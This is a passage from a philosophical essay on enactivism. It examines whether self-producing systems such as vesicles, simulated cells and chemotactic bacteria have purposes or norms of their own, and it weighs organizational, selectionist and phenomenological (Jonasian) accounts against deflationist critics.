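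Bitbol and Luisi (2004), in *Autopoiesis with or without cognition*, compared a similar vesicle with a micro-organism. They distinguished assimilation, the uptake and exchange of the usual nutrients, from accommodation, in which the organism adapts. They concluded that autopoiesis is necessary for life but not sufficient, because life also requires the lowest level of cognition. This is close to Di Paolo's position, although they were defining life and he was explaining how things could matter to a living system. Anyone who accepts their comparison should give up the claim that self-production is enough for sense-making, but could still think that a vesicle has the bare purpose of continuing to exist. The chemists' measurements are not evidence for or against such a purpose.

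Later chemists made the vesicles more lifelike. *Coupled Metabolic Cycles Allow Out‐of‐Equilibrium Autopoietic Vesicle Replication* describes vesicles made of molecules with two oily tails, which more closely resemble those in cell membranes. At first the bulky molecules formed vesicles, but the step that should have broken them down stalled. The chemists added a catalyst for this step, and the vesicles then lasted only as long as production kept pace with breakdown. This gives the vesicles something like the fragility that Jonas thought important, although they still depend on a catalyst that the chemists supplied.

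In a 2024 successor, *A Chemical Reaction Network Drives Complex Population Dynamics in Oscillating Self-Reproducing Vesicles*, the number of vesicles rises and falls repeatedly. The vesicles speed up their own production by helping an oily ingredient mix with one dissolved in water. When one ingredient runs out, another reaction destroys the vesicles. Hydrogen peroxide, which the chemists add at a constant rate, turns a waste product back into the missing ingredient, and the vesicles return. The same network of reactions causes both the collapse and the recovery, so a return from near extinction isn't by itself a sign that anything is regulating itself for its own good.

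*Degradation, Osmosis and the Emergence of Basic Functionalities*, from July 2026, describes synthetic systems in which damage leads to growth. They begin as micelles, which are small clumps of soap-like molecules with no watery inside. Light helps oxidize and break up some of the molecules, and the fragments that dissolve in water collect in the core. Water then flows in by osmosis, and the micelle swells and eventually becomes a vesicle with one compartment and a double-layered membrane. The chemistry explains how something resembling a cell can assemble without any biological parts. It's much less clear whether the light harms or helps the micelle. A chemist can call the same reactions degradation or development, and to choose between these words we'd need to know what counts as doing well for a micelle.

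### Cells on a grid

In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe tried to show self-production in a computer program. Their simulated world was a flat grid with three kinds of particle: substrate, catalyst and link. Near a catalyst, two substrate particles could join to make one link. Links could bond into chains, and a chain could close around the catalyst to form a membrane. Substrate could pass through the membrane, but links and the catalyst could not. Each link eventually broke down into substrate. If this left a gap in the membrane, another link drifting inside could fill it.

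The particles follow rules about their immediate neighbours, and none of these rules is about the cell. But anyone watching would say the cell was mending its membrane. This fits Maturana and Varela's early view, since it shows how an observer could see purpose in a process whose every step is local and mechanical. It doesn't show that the cell has no purpose, because enactivists never expected to find purpose in the rule for a single particle.

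In 1997 Barry McMullin and Varela re-examined the model and found that it didn't work as published. In their new version, the loose links inside the membrane bonded to one another, so few remained free to repair a break. They traced the difference to a rule that was in the original program but missing from the 1974 article. Under this rule, a loose link can't form a bond while it is next to an intact stretch of membrane. The links therefore stay loose until one reaches a break, where it can bond to the broken ends.

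So production and decay, the processes in the published account, weren't enough for lasting repair. The programmers also had to keep the repair material available. The missing rule did that job for them, but it applies to any loose link near a chain whether or not repair follows, which counts against saying that the rule exists *for* repair. The repair also isn't adaptive in any strong sense, because the catalyst doesn't produce links faster when the membrane has more gaps, and a cell close to falling apart follows the same fixed probabilities as an intact one.

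*The embodied transcendental* describes a later model, built by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, with a similar gap between repair and regulation. A substance passes through the membrane, whose components catalyse its conversion into repair material. Those components decay and leave holes, which the repair material fills when it touches their edges. The cell survives as long as the holes are few and small enough, but past a threshold it collapses. A badly damaged membrane has less catalyst for making repair material, so the cell becomes less able to recover as it nears collapse, which is almost the reverse of what Di Paolo wants.

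Bourgine and Stewart used the model to argue that autopoiesis and cognition are different things. They define a system as cognitive if what it senses triggers actions that keep it within its limits of viability. Bourgine (2010) accordingly holds that a system can be either autopoietic or cognitive without being both. Di Paolo can welcome the claim that autopoiesis is possible without cognition, but cognition without autopoiesis is harder for an enactivist to accept, because it allows a system to sense and act in this way without being alive.

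### What attracts a bacterium

Bacteria do much more than these vesicles and models, and their swimming is the behaviour that enactivists mention most. In the 1960s many biologists thought that bacteria swam towards a nutrient because they sensed the energy they got from it. Julius Adler, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, tested this idea on *E. coli* and published the results in 1969. Lecuit's lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*, reproduce much of the article.

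Adler filled a glass tube 0.2 millimetres wide with a solution of one chemical and pushed the tube into a drop of liquid containing about 50 million bacteria per millilitre. After an hour at 30 °C he took out the tube, washed the outside, and spread the contents on a plate. Each bacterium that had swum in could grow into a visible colony, so he counted the colonies the next day, with an error of about 15 per cent. He could detect attraction to glucose at a concentration as low as 4 × 10⁻⁷ moles per litre.

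He then tested whether bacteria's attraction to a chemical depends on their being able to use it. One mutant strain of *E. coli* had defects in all three genes for the enzymes needed to use the sugar galactose, and another strain lacked those genes entirely. Both still swam strongly towards galactose, which Adler had purified to make sure that traces of glucose weren't attracting them. Conversely, normal bacteria could grow on glycerol but weren't attracted to it. They also swam towards the amino acid serine but not towards pyruvate, which they make from serine and readily use. Adler concluded that the bacteria detect the attractants themselves, through at least five kinds of receptor, and don't need to metabolize them first.

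The mutant swims towards galactose even though it gets nothing from it, which is a problem for the idea that sugar attracts a bacterium because of what sugar does for it. The swimming also doesn't fit Di Paolo's definition very well, since the receptors respond to molecules outside the cell whether or not the cell is approaching the boundary of viability.

An enactivist might reply that the mutant is making a mistake, as people do when they enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy, and that only something with a purpose can make mistakes. But we can't tell from the colonies in Adler's dishes whether "mistake" is the right word, since he could predict the mutant's behaviour from its receptors alone. To call that behaviour mistaken, we need to consider what galactose does for normal bacteria, or did for the mutant's ancestors, and explain why this sets a standard for the mutant.

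Lecuit also reproduces an earlier article in which John Armstrong, Adler and Margaret Dahl isolated 40 mutants of *E. coli* that could swim but didn't gather around attractants. The one they studied closely grew at a normal rate and used up serine effectively, but it swam at random even when there was more serine, glucose or oxygen in one direction. So bacteria can keep producing themselves without steering towards food, at least when a laboratory provides enough of it. This only partly supports Di Paolo's separation of self-production from the regulation of behaviour, because the mutant presumably still regulated its internal chemistry.

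### When metabolism steers

Adler's conclusion became the standard view, but it doesn't hold for all bacteria. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews evidence that *Azospirillum brasilense* does almost the opposite of what Adler found in these tests. It isn't attracted to chemicals that resemble its attractants but that it can't metabolize. If experimenters block its use of one attractant, it ignores that attractant but still responds to the others. If it already has something else to live on, it stops responding to any of them. Even in *E. coli*, later researchers observed attraction to glycerol at levels similar to those at which Adler had found no attraction.

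In such cases the bacterium's movement depends on the state of its metabolism, which is much closer to adaptivity. Egbert and his colleagues wanted to know how simple a mechanism could do this. They simulated bacteria with no receptors. Inside each one, a catalyst used an energy source and a raw material to make more of itself, and it decayed if either ran short. The bacteria swam in straight lines and occasionally tumbled, meaning they stopped and turned in a random direction. The more catalyst a bacterium contained, the more often it tumbled, so it mostly turned on the spot when well fed and kept travelling when hungry.

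They placed 100 of these bacteria in a square 200 units wide and ran six experiments, most of them with several repeats:

- With one source of food, the bacteria gathered around it.
- When there was also a different food everywhere, they no longer gathered, because they had enough to keep tumbling wherever they were.
- With two sources in different corners, bacteria gathered at both. Halfway through, the experimenters added a chemical that blocked the use of one food, and the bacteria left that corner but not the other.
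- In a square with food everywhere, the bacteria moved away from a substance that blocked their metabolism.
- When the two necessary ingredients were on opposite sides, only bacteria that had already picked up the one on the left settled near the one on the right.
- With two ingredients and a poison spread unevenly across the square, 5,000 bacteria from 50 runs collected where the combination allowed their metabolism to run well, and not where either ingredient was most plentiful.

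The last two results matter most to the question of purpose. Whether a substance attracted a bacterium depended on what that bacterium needed at the time to keep its chemistry going. Egbert and colleagues point out that such a bacterium could respond appropriately to a poison that neither it nor any ancestor had ever met. If two substances were poisonous separately but nourishing together, it would avoid each alone but stay where it found both. Egbert and colleagues call this an "ongoing evaluation" of the environment through the metabolism.

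Enactivists can use the model to answer the charge that sense-making is too vague to study, but they can't infer a purpose from it. "Evaluation" here means that the environment affects the amount of catalyst, which affects the chance of tumbling. The modellers built in the second effect and chose the reaction rates by hand so that the behaviour would appear. In the model, swimming uses no energy and the food never runs out.

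Egbert and his colleagues found only a loose connection between the behaviour and self-production, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to link the two. They say that the catalyst doesn't strictly need to make more of itself, and that a simple reaction turning food into a product would reproduce much of the behaviour. The reactions also don't produce the membrane, which the program simply assumes. So the simulated bacteria aren't autopoietic, and they'd gather around food in much the same way if their chemistry produced nothing that it needed.

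The simulated bacteria may also not fit the definition of adaptivity, because they respond to the level of catalyst and not to whether it is rising or falling. A bacterium with very little catalyst keeps travelling even if it has just begun to recover. *E. coli* does respond to a trend, but in the concentration outside the cell, while the second cell in my example responded to a trend in its own energy. Egbert and his colleagues mention a later version of the model in which one extra reactant makes the bacteria climb gradients, so responding to a trend may not require much more machinery.

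Neither way of steering is always best. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared simple versions of both and found situations in which each failed to prolong survival. A simple switch between them worked better. There is evidence that *E. coli* has both kinds of mechanism. We can compare the strategies by how long the bacteria last, as an engineer compares light bulbs, without deciding whether lasting longer is good for the bacteria.

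### The thermostat

The deflationist replies that regulation is just more mechanism. A thermostat set to twenty degrees also responds differently to cooling and to warming, but we don't conclude that the cold is bad for it. A cell's regulation involves many more parts, but Maturana would say that the cell's present structure determines what each part does, just as a thermostat's structure does. If self-production doesn't amount to a purpose, it's hard to see why adding regulation would change that.

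Chemists have put something like a thermostat inside a vesicle. *A synthetic metabolic network for physicochemical homeostasis* describes vesicles that contain a pathway for making ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. The pathway keeps the level of ATP constant when demand for it changes, so these vesicles, unlike the oleic acid vesicles, do regulate a variable. But the chemists supplied the pathway and chose what it should regulate, and the vesicles don't build their own enzymes. If regulation were sufficient for having a purpose of one's own, there would be a good case that these vesicles have one, which most enactivists would rather not accept.

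Di Paolo replies that a thermostat doesn't produce the norm it serves. The people in the room chose twenty degrees. If they turn the dial to fifteen, seventeen degrees goes from too cold to too warm, but this makes no difference to the thermostat's own survival. The energy level at which a cell falls apart depends on the processes that make up the cell, not on anyone's choice, and the cell's regulation helps to keep those processes going.

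This reply also explains why Di Paolo's account of purpose still needs self-production once it includes adaptivity. Adaptivity only keeps a system away from a boundary, and on his view self-production makes that boundary the system's own. The oleic acid vesicles have a boundary of this sort but don't regulate themselves with respect to it, while the ATP vesicles regulate a level that somebody else picked. A bacterium has a boundary of its own and regulates itself with respect to it.

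Bich and Arnellos draw a related contrast between autopoietic theory and Ashby's account of stability, which Villalobos uses against the enactivists. They argue that Ashby was concerned with how a machine's states change while its components stay the same, whereas autopoietic theory is about components that are continually transformed. They credit the embryologist Paul Weiss with a distinction between operating and maintaining. The parts of a thermostat operate together but don't maintain one another, while each part of a cell has to contribute to both. On this reading, the thermostat analogy captures how a cell responds to a disturbance but not why the cell continues to exist.

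The deflationist can make the analogy closer, though. Many laptops turn on a fan when the processor gets hot, and a processor that got hot enough would stop working. This limit depends on what the processor is made of, not just on the user's taste, and the fan protects the machine that controls it. Di Paolo can answer that engineers chose the temperature at which the fan starts, and that a laptop doesn't make its own processor. Both points are true, but the bacterium didn't choose the sensitivity of its receptors either, since natural selection shaped them. Di Paolo's answer therefore has to depend on the fact that a bacterium makes its own parts.

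I think that difference is real, and it shows that a cell isn't simply a complicated thermostat. It is less obvious why it should be the difference that matters. When a cell makes its own parts, it makes itself into something that certain conditions would destroy. To say that it "produces a norm" by doing so is to claim that avoiding those conditions is a standard for the cell, and not only necessary for its existence. A deflationist can accept all the experiments with bacteria and vesicles, and the definition of adaptivity, without accepting that claim.

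## Whether staying alive sets a standard of good and bad

The argument from survival to norms can be very short:

1. A cell exists only while it renews its membrane.
2. Therefore, the cell ought to renew its membrane.

Some people prefer the milder conclusion that renewing the membrane is good for the cell. Mossio and colleagues argue that a self-maintaining system "must behave in a specific way, otherwise it would cease to exist". They think this makes the norm objective, since nobody's opinion affects whether the cell falls apart.

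The premise is objective, but it doesn't establish a norm. An eclipse just as objectively exists only while the moon is in front of the sun, and it doesn't follow that the moon ought to stay there or that its moving on is bad for the eclipse. The step from the premise to a norm looks easier than it is because "must", like "need" in Weber and Varela's argument, is ambiguous. It can mean that the system won't exist otherwise, or that it would be failing if it did anything else.

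A cell helps bring about the conditions it depends on, whereas an eclipse has no influence on the moon, but this difference doesn't establish a standard of good and bad either. The philosopher Justin Garson uses panic attacks as a counterexample to the organizational account. In a panic attack, fear makes the heart race, and noticing the racing heart adds to the fear. The attack keeps itself going for a while, but it would be odd to say that the heart ought to race so that the panic can continue.

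In 1740 David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. People who want to make that move for the cell need a further premise, and there are at least three they might use:

- A norm just is a condition of a self-maintaining system's existence.
- It is good for such a system to continue.
- The system itself treats its continuing as good.

If norms just are conditions of existence, the conclusion restates the premise. "The cell ought to renew its membrane" would mean that the cell will fall apart if it doesn't, and Villalobos and Ward could accept that without changing their position. But some identities are discoveries, as when chemists found that water is H₂O. An enactivist could likewise claim that when people call something harmful to a plant, they have been talking about the plant's conditions of existence all along. That claim could be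 false, so we can test it against cases.

If it is good for the cell to continue, whatever it needs to continue is good as a means. But that premise is already a claim about value and needs its own support. Neo-Aristotelian philosophers would be sympathetic to it, since they think moral goodness is one instance of a natural goodness that plants and animals also have. Their idea of an organism's flourishing seems to have no place in modern biology, but Moosavi's *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness* defends it using the organizational account of functions. This defence would be circular if the organizational account had to assume that it is good for an organism to continue.

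Di Paolo's view is closest to the idea that a living system treats its own continuation as good. A cell that responds to a fall in its energy treats the fall as bad, at least in its behaviour. But something can be bad for an organism that doesn't respond to it. Carbon monoxide, for example, kills people even though they can't smell it. Barandiaran and Egbert therefore distinguish between establishing norms and following them. Using a simple model of a metabolism, they calculated the smallest constant increase in food that would bring the system back from states outside its viable range. A state that needs a larger increase counts as worse. Yet nothing in the metabolism has to register these amounts, and Barandiaran and Egbert say that if nothing does, it makes no sense to say the norms affect behaviour.

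### Whose good?

A candle flame also has conditions of existence, since it goes out without oxygen. If norms are just such conditions, putting a glass over a candle is bad for the flame. Defenders of the organizational account can answer that only the conditions of closed systems count, and that the flame isn't closed. This excludes the flame but doesn't explain why closure should turn a condition into a standard. The idea that a system treats its continued existence as good excludes the flame more naturally, because a flame short of oxygen does nothing extra to get more.

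García-Valdecasas argues in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that a process has a purpose only if it takes place for the good of an individual, and he thinks the flame has no individual to benefit. He agrees with Hacker that sweat glands have a purpose because the steady temperature they make possible is good for the animal, not merely because they make it possible.

He asks who could benefit from the reactions in an autocatalytic set. It can't be the original molecules, because the reactions produce different ones. It might be the type of molecule, or the set as a whole, but he regards both as abstractions. He then raises the same question about the organizational account. Its defenders may assume that a closed set of constraints exists for the sake of an individual, but he says they never argue for this.

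On their account, the beneficiary is the organism, which consists of the processes that depend on one another. García-Valdecasas would object that a collection of constraints isn't yet an individual. But a cell also replaces its molecules, so if replacement makes the chemical set a mere abstraction, it's hard to see why the cell isn't one too.

However, identifying an individual doesn't show that anything benefits it. An engineer can identify which bridge rust is weakening, but the rust is bad for the people who use the bridge, not for the bridge itself. Even if the organizational account identifies the beneficiary, it still has to explain what makes survival a benefit.

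The same goes for Deacon's teleodynamics, which García-Valdecasas prefers. Because he defines the autogen's target state physically, he can identify an individual without mentioning benefit. But he uses the same ambiguous "must" to explain why the system has norms, saying that "there is something that the system must do to preserve its integrity".

### Organisms that bring about their own deaths

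Sockeye salmon stop eating when they return from the sea to the rivers where they hatched, and they die soon after spawning. While a human hand is forming in the womb, cells between the fingers dismantle themselves with their own enzymes, which separates the fingers. Some bacteria die in a similar way when a virus infects them. They shut themselves down before the virus can finish copying itself, which protects the bacteria nearby.

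If an organism's norms are the conditions of its own existence, all of these are failures. Biologists consider them normal, and would instead suspect that something was wrong with a salmon that stayed at sea and never spawned, or with a hand in which the cells between the fingers had survived.

One reply is that the standard comes from a larger system. The cells in the hand belong to a body, and perhaps the body's survival sets the standard for them. This works well for damaged cells that might otherwise become cancerous, but less well for fingers, since people with joined fingers can live as long as anyone else. Some defenders of the organizational account treat the salmon and its offspring as parts of one self-maintaining system that extends over generations. For the bacterium, they would have to include its neighbours.

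Each of these larger systems may be real, but we risk choosing the system to fit a verdict we've already reached. We think the salmon ought to spawn, so we look for something that survives because it does. The norm then also belongs to the lineage and not to the salmon, but enactivists wanted to explain how things could be good or bad for an individual organism.

Enactivists could instead accept that spawning is bad for the salmon. Parents who run into a burning house to save a child do something that is bad for them, and their choice doesn't show that burns are harmless. I think this is the better reply, and it still allows survival to be one standard among others. But it means giving up Weber and Varela's claim that changes in an organism are always directed at maintaining itself. And if we judge what a salmon treats as good by what it does, it seems to treat spawning as more important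 than staying alive, and that norm can't come from its own survival.

### What survival leaves out

Suppose a kitten that is warm, safe and well fed chases a leaf across the floor. Its survival doesn't depend on catching the leaf. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, argues that enactivists can't explain what is good about cases like this. If the only basic value is to persist, then norms can only rule out the states that would destroy the organism, and they make no distinction among the others.

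Barrett traces the problem to *The Embodied Mind*, the 1991 book in which Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out the enactive approach. They rejected the idea that organisms evolve towards the best solution to a problem, and held only that what isn't viable gets eliminated. Weber and Varela later described self-maintenance as self-affirmation, which sounds more positive, but Barrett can't tell whether they went beyond ruling out what isn't viable. He thinks that even Di Paolo's adaptive organism aims only to get back to safety, not to become a new version of itself, and that any improvement in its organization is luck. He also thinks that, on Di Paolo's definition, whatever an organism does when it is comfortably viable may not count as behaviour.

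Chasing a leaf seems to be good for a kitten even if the kitten dies the following week, before it has hunted anything. So the good of play does not seem to depend on its helping the kitten survive later as practice for hunting, though that may well be why kittens play. Saying that an organism is better off the further it is from danger does not help much either, because the ideal life for a kitten would then be to lie still in a warm place next to a large supply of food.

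Di Paolo and others have also suggested that a single organism can contain several selves, each of which maintains itself. A habit might be one such self, since acting on a habit keeps it going. Barrett thinks this helps, because it gives the organism more to protect than its metabolism. But the only value each self has is still its own persistence, so having several selves gives the organism more to avoid but nothing more to aim at.

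Barrett wants to keep the enactivists' idea that an organism and its values develop together, but he suggests that enactivists may have to stop treating persistence as the basic value. He recognizes that this would create a problem, because positive norms seem to conflict with autonomy, the idea that an organism's norms come from its own organization. Self-production could explain why an organism has to avoid starvation, but it's much harder to see how it could explain why chasing leaves is worthwhile. Philosophers who believe in flourishing can say that play is part of a good life for a cat, but this relies on a standard for cats in general, which this particular kitten didn't produce by making its own cells.

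### Mistakes that nobody can correct

In *Enactivism, action and normativity*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015) doubt that a lone organism can set and follow norms. They rely on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following.

Wittgenstein imagined a pupil learning to add 2 who answers correctly until he reaches 1000, then gives 1004 as the next number. The pupil insists that he is carrying on as before, because he thought the rule was to add 2 until he reached 1000, then to add 4 for the next thousand, and to go up by a further 2 at each thousand after that. All his earlier answers fit this rule. If the pupil's own interpretation settled what was right, he could make any answer right by choosing a suitable interpretation, and "right" would no longer mean anything.

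Heras-Escribano and colleagues think sense-making has the same defect. On the enactivist view, as they understand it, an organism responds to things in its own way, and its response meets the norm as long as it helps the organism stay stable. Answering 1004 does the pupil no harm, so by that standard he hasn't made a mistake, though obviously he has. They conclude that norms require a difference between seeming right and being right, and that the agent must be able to realize it has gone wrong. People learn to tell the difference from others who correct them. Someone who has learned this can then follow a rule on his own, as Robinson Crusoe could if he named the trees on his island, provided another person could in principle understand the rule and judge whether he was following it.

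The comparison with the pupil doesn't quite work, because a bacterium's response doesn't determine whether the response is useful to it. Adler's mutant swam towards galactose even though galactose didn't feed it. The bacterium has no way of realizing that it has gone wrong. This seems a good reason not to say that it follows a rule, but a weaker reason to deny that anything can be bad for it, since a long drought seems bad for an oak tree, which has never learned a rule.

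This defence doesn't entirely suit enactivists, who wanted things to matter from the organism's own point of view. The oak and the mutant suggest that something can be harmful without mattering in that way. Enactivists could reply that adaptivity supplies a simple kind of correction, as when a cell reverses a dangerous fall in its energy. But if correction means recognizing an error, reversing a fall in energy isn't enough, because a thermostat reverses a fall in temperature without recognizing an error.

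Heras-Escribano and colleagues also claim, more radically, that norms aren't facts. They think that when we say a bacterium is searching for food, we are making sense of what it does rather than describing it. They quote the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who said that a camera can't separately record the skill in a skilful performance, because the skill "is not a happening at all". In *Naturalism, non-factualism, and normative situated behaviour*, Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo-García (2018) extend the claim to what people do without reflection. They say that enactivists and reductionists both mistakenly assume that an explanation in terms of norms has to describe facts. If they are right, no biological fact can ground norms, including self-production.

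Like Maturana, Heras-Escribano and colleagues think that talk of purposes depends on the people who use it. They think nobody can understand an agent's behaviour without such talk, whereas Maturana thought it was unnecessary for explaining how living things work.

*Enactivism and Normativity* is more conciliatory. It looks for norms in gestures of approval and disapproval about aesthetic matters, which both Wittgenstein and John Dewey discussed. Someone who winces at a crooked picture and straightens it is applying a standard without stating a rule. Such examples may help enactivists explain how people share standards through what they do, but they don't apply to bacteria, which don't make such gestures.

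### Norms from ancestors

Many philosophers of biology think that norms in living things come from natural selection. On this account, which Ruth Millikan did much to develop, a heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that caused hearts to be passed on. Animals whose hearts pumped blood well left more offspring, so pumping is the heart's function. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise didn't help animals leave more offspring, so it isn't a function.

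This account easily explains what is wrong with a heart that can't pump. The heart belongs to a line of organs that spread because they pumped, so pumping is still its function. The account also explains the salmon, because salmon that put all their energy into spawning left more descendants than salmon that kept some in reserve.

The organizational account has more trouble with the heart. It identifies a function by what a part currently contributes to the system, and a heart that doesn't pump contributes nothing. Its defenders can answer that the rest of the body still depends on pumping, and that this dependence sets the standard even when the heart falls short of it. But someone with a weak heart may live for years by being less active. If survival is the only standard, that heart is good enough. To call it defective, one would have to say that the body itself treats weak pumping as a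 problem.

When the heart pumps too little blood, the kidneys retain salt and water, which raises blood pressure. This helps at first, but over months the extra fluid strains the heart and weakens it further. The response probably evolved to deal with bleeding and dehydration, which were more common threats to our ancestors than chronic heart failure. The organizational account can explain why the result is harmful, but we need evolutionary history to explain why the body responds this way.

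The two accounts differ most clearly over a newly assembled cell. Suppose chemists copied a living bacterium molecule by molecule, but with one of its membrane pumps jammed. On the selection account, nothing has malfunctioned, because the pump has no ancestors and so no function. On the organizational account, the pump malfunctions from the start if the rest of the cell depends on it. If the copy survived and multiplied, its descendants' pumps would gradually acquire functions on the selection account, even if they were no different from the originals.

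Most people would probably call the jammed pump broken. This wouldn't trouble Millikan much, because she didn't mean to analyse the ordinary meaning of "function". She offered a theoretical definition, which she valued for what it explained. That is a reasonable defence, but an organizational theorist could defend defining norms as conditions of existence in the same way.

Selection also doesn't close the gap between "is" and "ought". Earlier hearts spread because they pumped, but we need a further premise to conclude that this one ought to pump. And selection doesn't always favour what is good for an organism. Some mice carry a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype, which males with one copy pass on to far more than half of their offspring. Depending on the version, having two copies either kills mice before birth or makes males sterile. The DNA spreads because of its effect on sperm,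 so on the selection account it may have a function, but it's hard to find any sense in which that function is good for the mouse.

Biologists and philosophers who study simple organisms sometimes avoid choosing between these accounts. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, defines norms as limits on viability that cause a system to reorganize when it crosses them. This definition is compatible with several views about where norms come from, and Šekrst does not side with either Millikan or the enactivists. The definition suits research on fungi, which can regrow in the direction of food they found earlier, even after being moved. A researcher can study how a fungus adjusts to stress without first deciding whether its norms come from its ancestors or from its own organization.

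The definition combines a condition of existence with a response, so it excludes the candle flame, but it need not exclude machines. Šekrst takes the idea from Ashby, who described systems, not necessarily living, that change how they respond when an important variable leaves its safe range. Šekrst thinks that such internal limits supply the intrinsic purpose that critics found missing from cybernetics. Villalobos uses Ashby's work to argue that organisms only look purposive. Šekrst and Villalobos can draw opposite conclusions from the same mechanism because the definition specifies when a system will reorganize, but not whether going beyond the limit is bad for it.

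## Whether our own experience of living is evidence

Weber and Varela thought that the science of self-organization could not show that organisms have purposes without drawing on lived experience. They took this idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that because people are living things themselves, they have evidence about living things that no outside observer could collect. If he was right, our own experience may supply the premise that the argument from self-production lacks.

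### What a mathematical god would miss

Jonas imagined a god who knows the world only as matter spread out in space. According to Hverven and Netland's *Projection or encounter?* (2021), he thought this god would know all the physics and chemistry of an eye but not what it is like to see. The god could also track every molecule that passes through an organism without noticing that the organism is an individual with a centre of its own. Human beings know about both because they see and are alive. Jonas concluded that the god's mathematical description of the world leaves something out, and that "life can be known only by life".

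We find purpose in our own experience. A thirsty person who reaches for a glass doesn't have to watch her arm to work out that she wants water. Jonas thought that no evidence is more immediate than this, and that materialists disregard it. He also thought that they contradict themselves in practice when they argue that there are no purposes, because trying to convince an audience is acting for a purpose.

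So far this concerns only human beings, but Jonas extended it by appealing to Darwin. He reasoned that if we are related to the other animals, they have some degree of the inner life we know in ourselves. He extended this even to single cells, because every organism has a metabolism, which he saw as a continual effort to go on existing. Hverven and Netland add that, given evolution, anyone who accepts purposes in people but nowhere else in nature has to explain the exception.

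Weber and Varela, following Jonas closely, argue that we have evidence of purpose in ourselves because "before being scientists we are first living beings." This evidence, they say, lets us understand other creatures when we watch them struggle to continue, starting with bacteria that swim away from a repellent. Thompson likewise says in *Mind in Life* that we can discover the inwardness of living things because we experience our own bodily selfhood.

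Enactivists needed something like this because they were already describing very simple things in terms taken from human experience. Kee (2018), in *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism*, points out that *The Embodied Mind* attributed a minimal kind of interpretation to Bittorio, a small computer model. Varela, Thompson and Rosch admitted there that this was "a far cry" from the kinds of interpretation that depend on experience. Jonas seemed to offer a way to connect the two, at least for living things.

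### Recognizing life and being alive

"Life can be known only by life" may be a claim about how people recognize living things, or a claim about what living things are. The first claim is plausible, since someone who had never acted for a purpose might watch a dog dig for a bone and see only moving paws. But this shows only that we need our own experience to have the concept of purpose, not that the concept fits everything that prompts us to use it.

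In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. Almost everyone described it as a story, with characters who chased, hid and fought. The viewers presumably needed their own experience of chasing and hiding to see the film this way, but the shapes had no aims.

Jonas relies on shared descent and shared metabolism to reach a conclusion about what a bacterium is. Shared descent doesn't show that bacteria have purposes. Humans have bones and bacteria don't, although they have a common ancestor, and nobody thinks bone is a mysterious exception in nature. It developed gradually in some lineages and not in others. Purpose may have developed the same way, perhaps along with nervous systems. Jonas has a good objection to anyone who attributes full purpose to humans and none to apes, but purpose could have developed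 gradually and still have begun after life did.

Metabolism poses a different problem because we don't experience it. A patient under deep anaesthesia goes on metabolizing, but she will not remember striving for anything. When she is awake, she feels thirst and effort, but not her liver cells renewing their membranes. Weber and Varela add to the difficulty by holding that a many-celled body is not an autopoietic unit. On their view, then, the thing whose purposes we know from within differs from a bacterium in the respect that was supposed to matter.

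An enactivist could answer that thirst is how an animal feels a shortage of water, so the purposes we feel serve our metabolism. That is true, and it may explain why animals evolved to feel thirsty. But although an animal wants water because its cells need it, this doesn't show that the cells want anything.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

Villalobos and Ward had already contrasted the strict naturalism of autopoietic theory with what they called the "existentialist" attitude of enactivism. In a 2016 article on enactivism's "Jonasian turn", they objected to the inference from human experience to the experience of all living things. They called it anthropomorphic, meaning that it credits other things with human traits. They also thought it broke the rule of scientific method against appealing to unexplained purposes in nature. The objection is especially awkward for enactivists, because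 they want to give cognitive science a new paradigm. Villalobos and Ward said enactivists should either drop the inference or describe a kind of science in which it would be acceptable.

Hverven and Netland reply that this confuses a method with a finding. They quote Jonas, who wrote that the exclusion of purpose "is not an inductive result but an a priori prohibition of modern science". Scientists agreed to explain things without purposes, partly because nobody can measure a purpose, rather than searching for purposes and finding none. In a story told by the physicist Arthur Eddington, a man makes a similar mistake when he studies sea life with a coarse net and concludes that there are no small fish.

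Eddington's man would be just as wrong to conclude that there *are* small fish, and Hverven and Netland accept that Jonas needs a separate argument for purposes. Their reply also only partly works against Villalobos and Ward, who themselves describe the ban as an assumption about method. They object that enactivists can't join the sciences while ignoring how scientists work. And the ban covers only unexplained purposes. It rules out using our experience of striving in place of an explanation, but Mossio and Bich, for example, could still offer closure of constraints as an explanation of purpose.

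Jonas can escape the objection more easily than his followers. He asked only that we stay open to the idea that science "may not tell the whole story about nature", and he doesn't seem to have wanted biologists to put purposes into their theories. Weber and Varela do want to bring value and subjectivity back into biology, so they have to say how a biologist could check whether something has them.

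*Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, one of several short commentaries printed with the article, argues that Villalobos and Ward overlooked the scientific case for purpose, and that enactivists pay too little attention to human experience rather than too much. But Weber and Varela thought the scientific case needed help from experience, and if they were right, it can't answer Villalobos and Ward's objection.

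De Jesus (2016), in *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, argues that "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that the critics' own view is open to the same accusation. He also thinks they need to say more about why anthropomorphism conflicts with science. The word does cover different things. Every theory of life is human in the sense that people made it from human concepts, including Maturana's, since he insisted that everything said is said by an observer. Crediting a cell with concern for itself goes much further, and Villalobos and Ward can still object to that while admitting that they start from a human point of view.

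Other writers think that some anthropomorphism is legitimate. Gaitsch (2016), in *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method*, suggests that a modern form of it fits the variety of today's life sciences, and that phenomenologists can't do without it. Kee cites the primatologist Frans de Waal, who recommends a "critical anthropomorphism" and suspects that people who rail against the practice are often uncomfortable with the idea that humans are animals. Comparing an ape with a person can be critical because we can give up the comparison if it leads us to expect something that the ape then doesn't do. It's much harder to say what a bacterium would have to do to make Weber and Varela give up the idea that it is concerned for itself.

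Maturana also contributed a commentary, *Confusion of Reflective Domains?* (2016). He calls the article "very interesting" but says that he will not address it directly. Instead, he makes four remarks about how the confusion of domains, an old theme of his, affects the way people think about biology and culture.

### Experience on Maturana's terms

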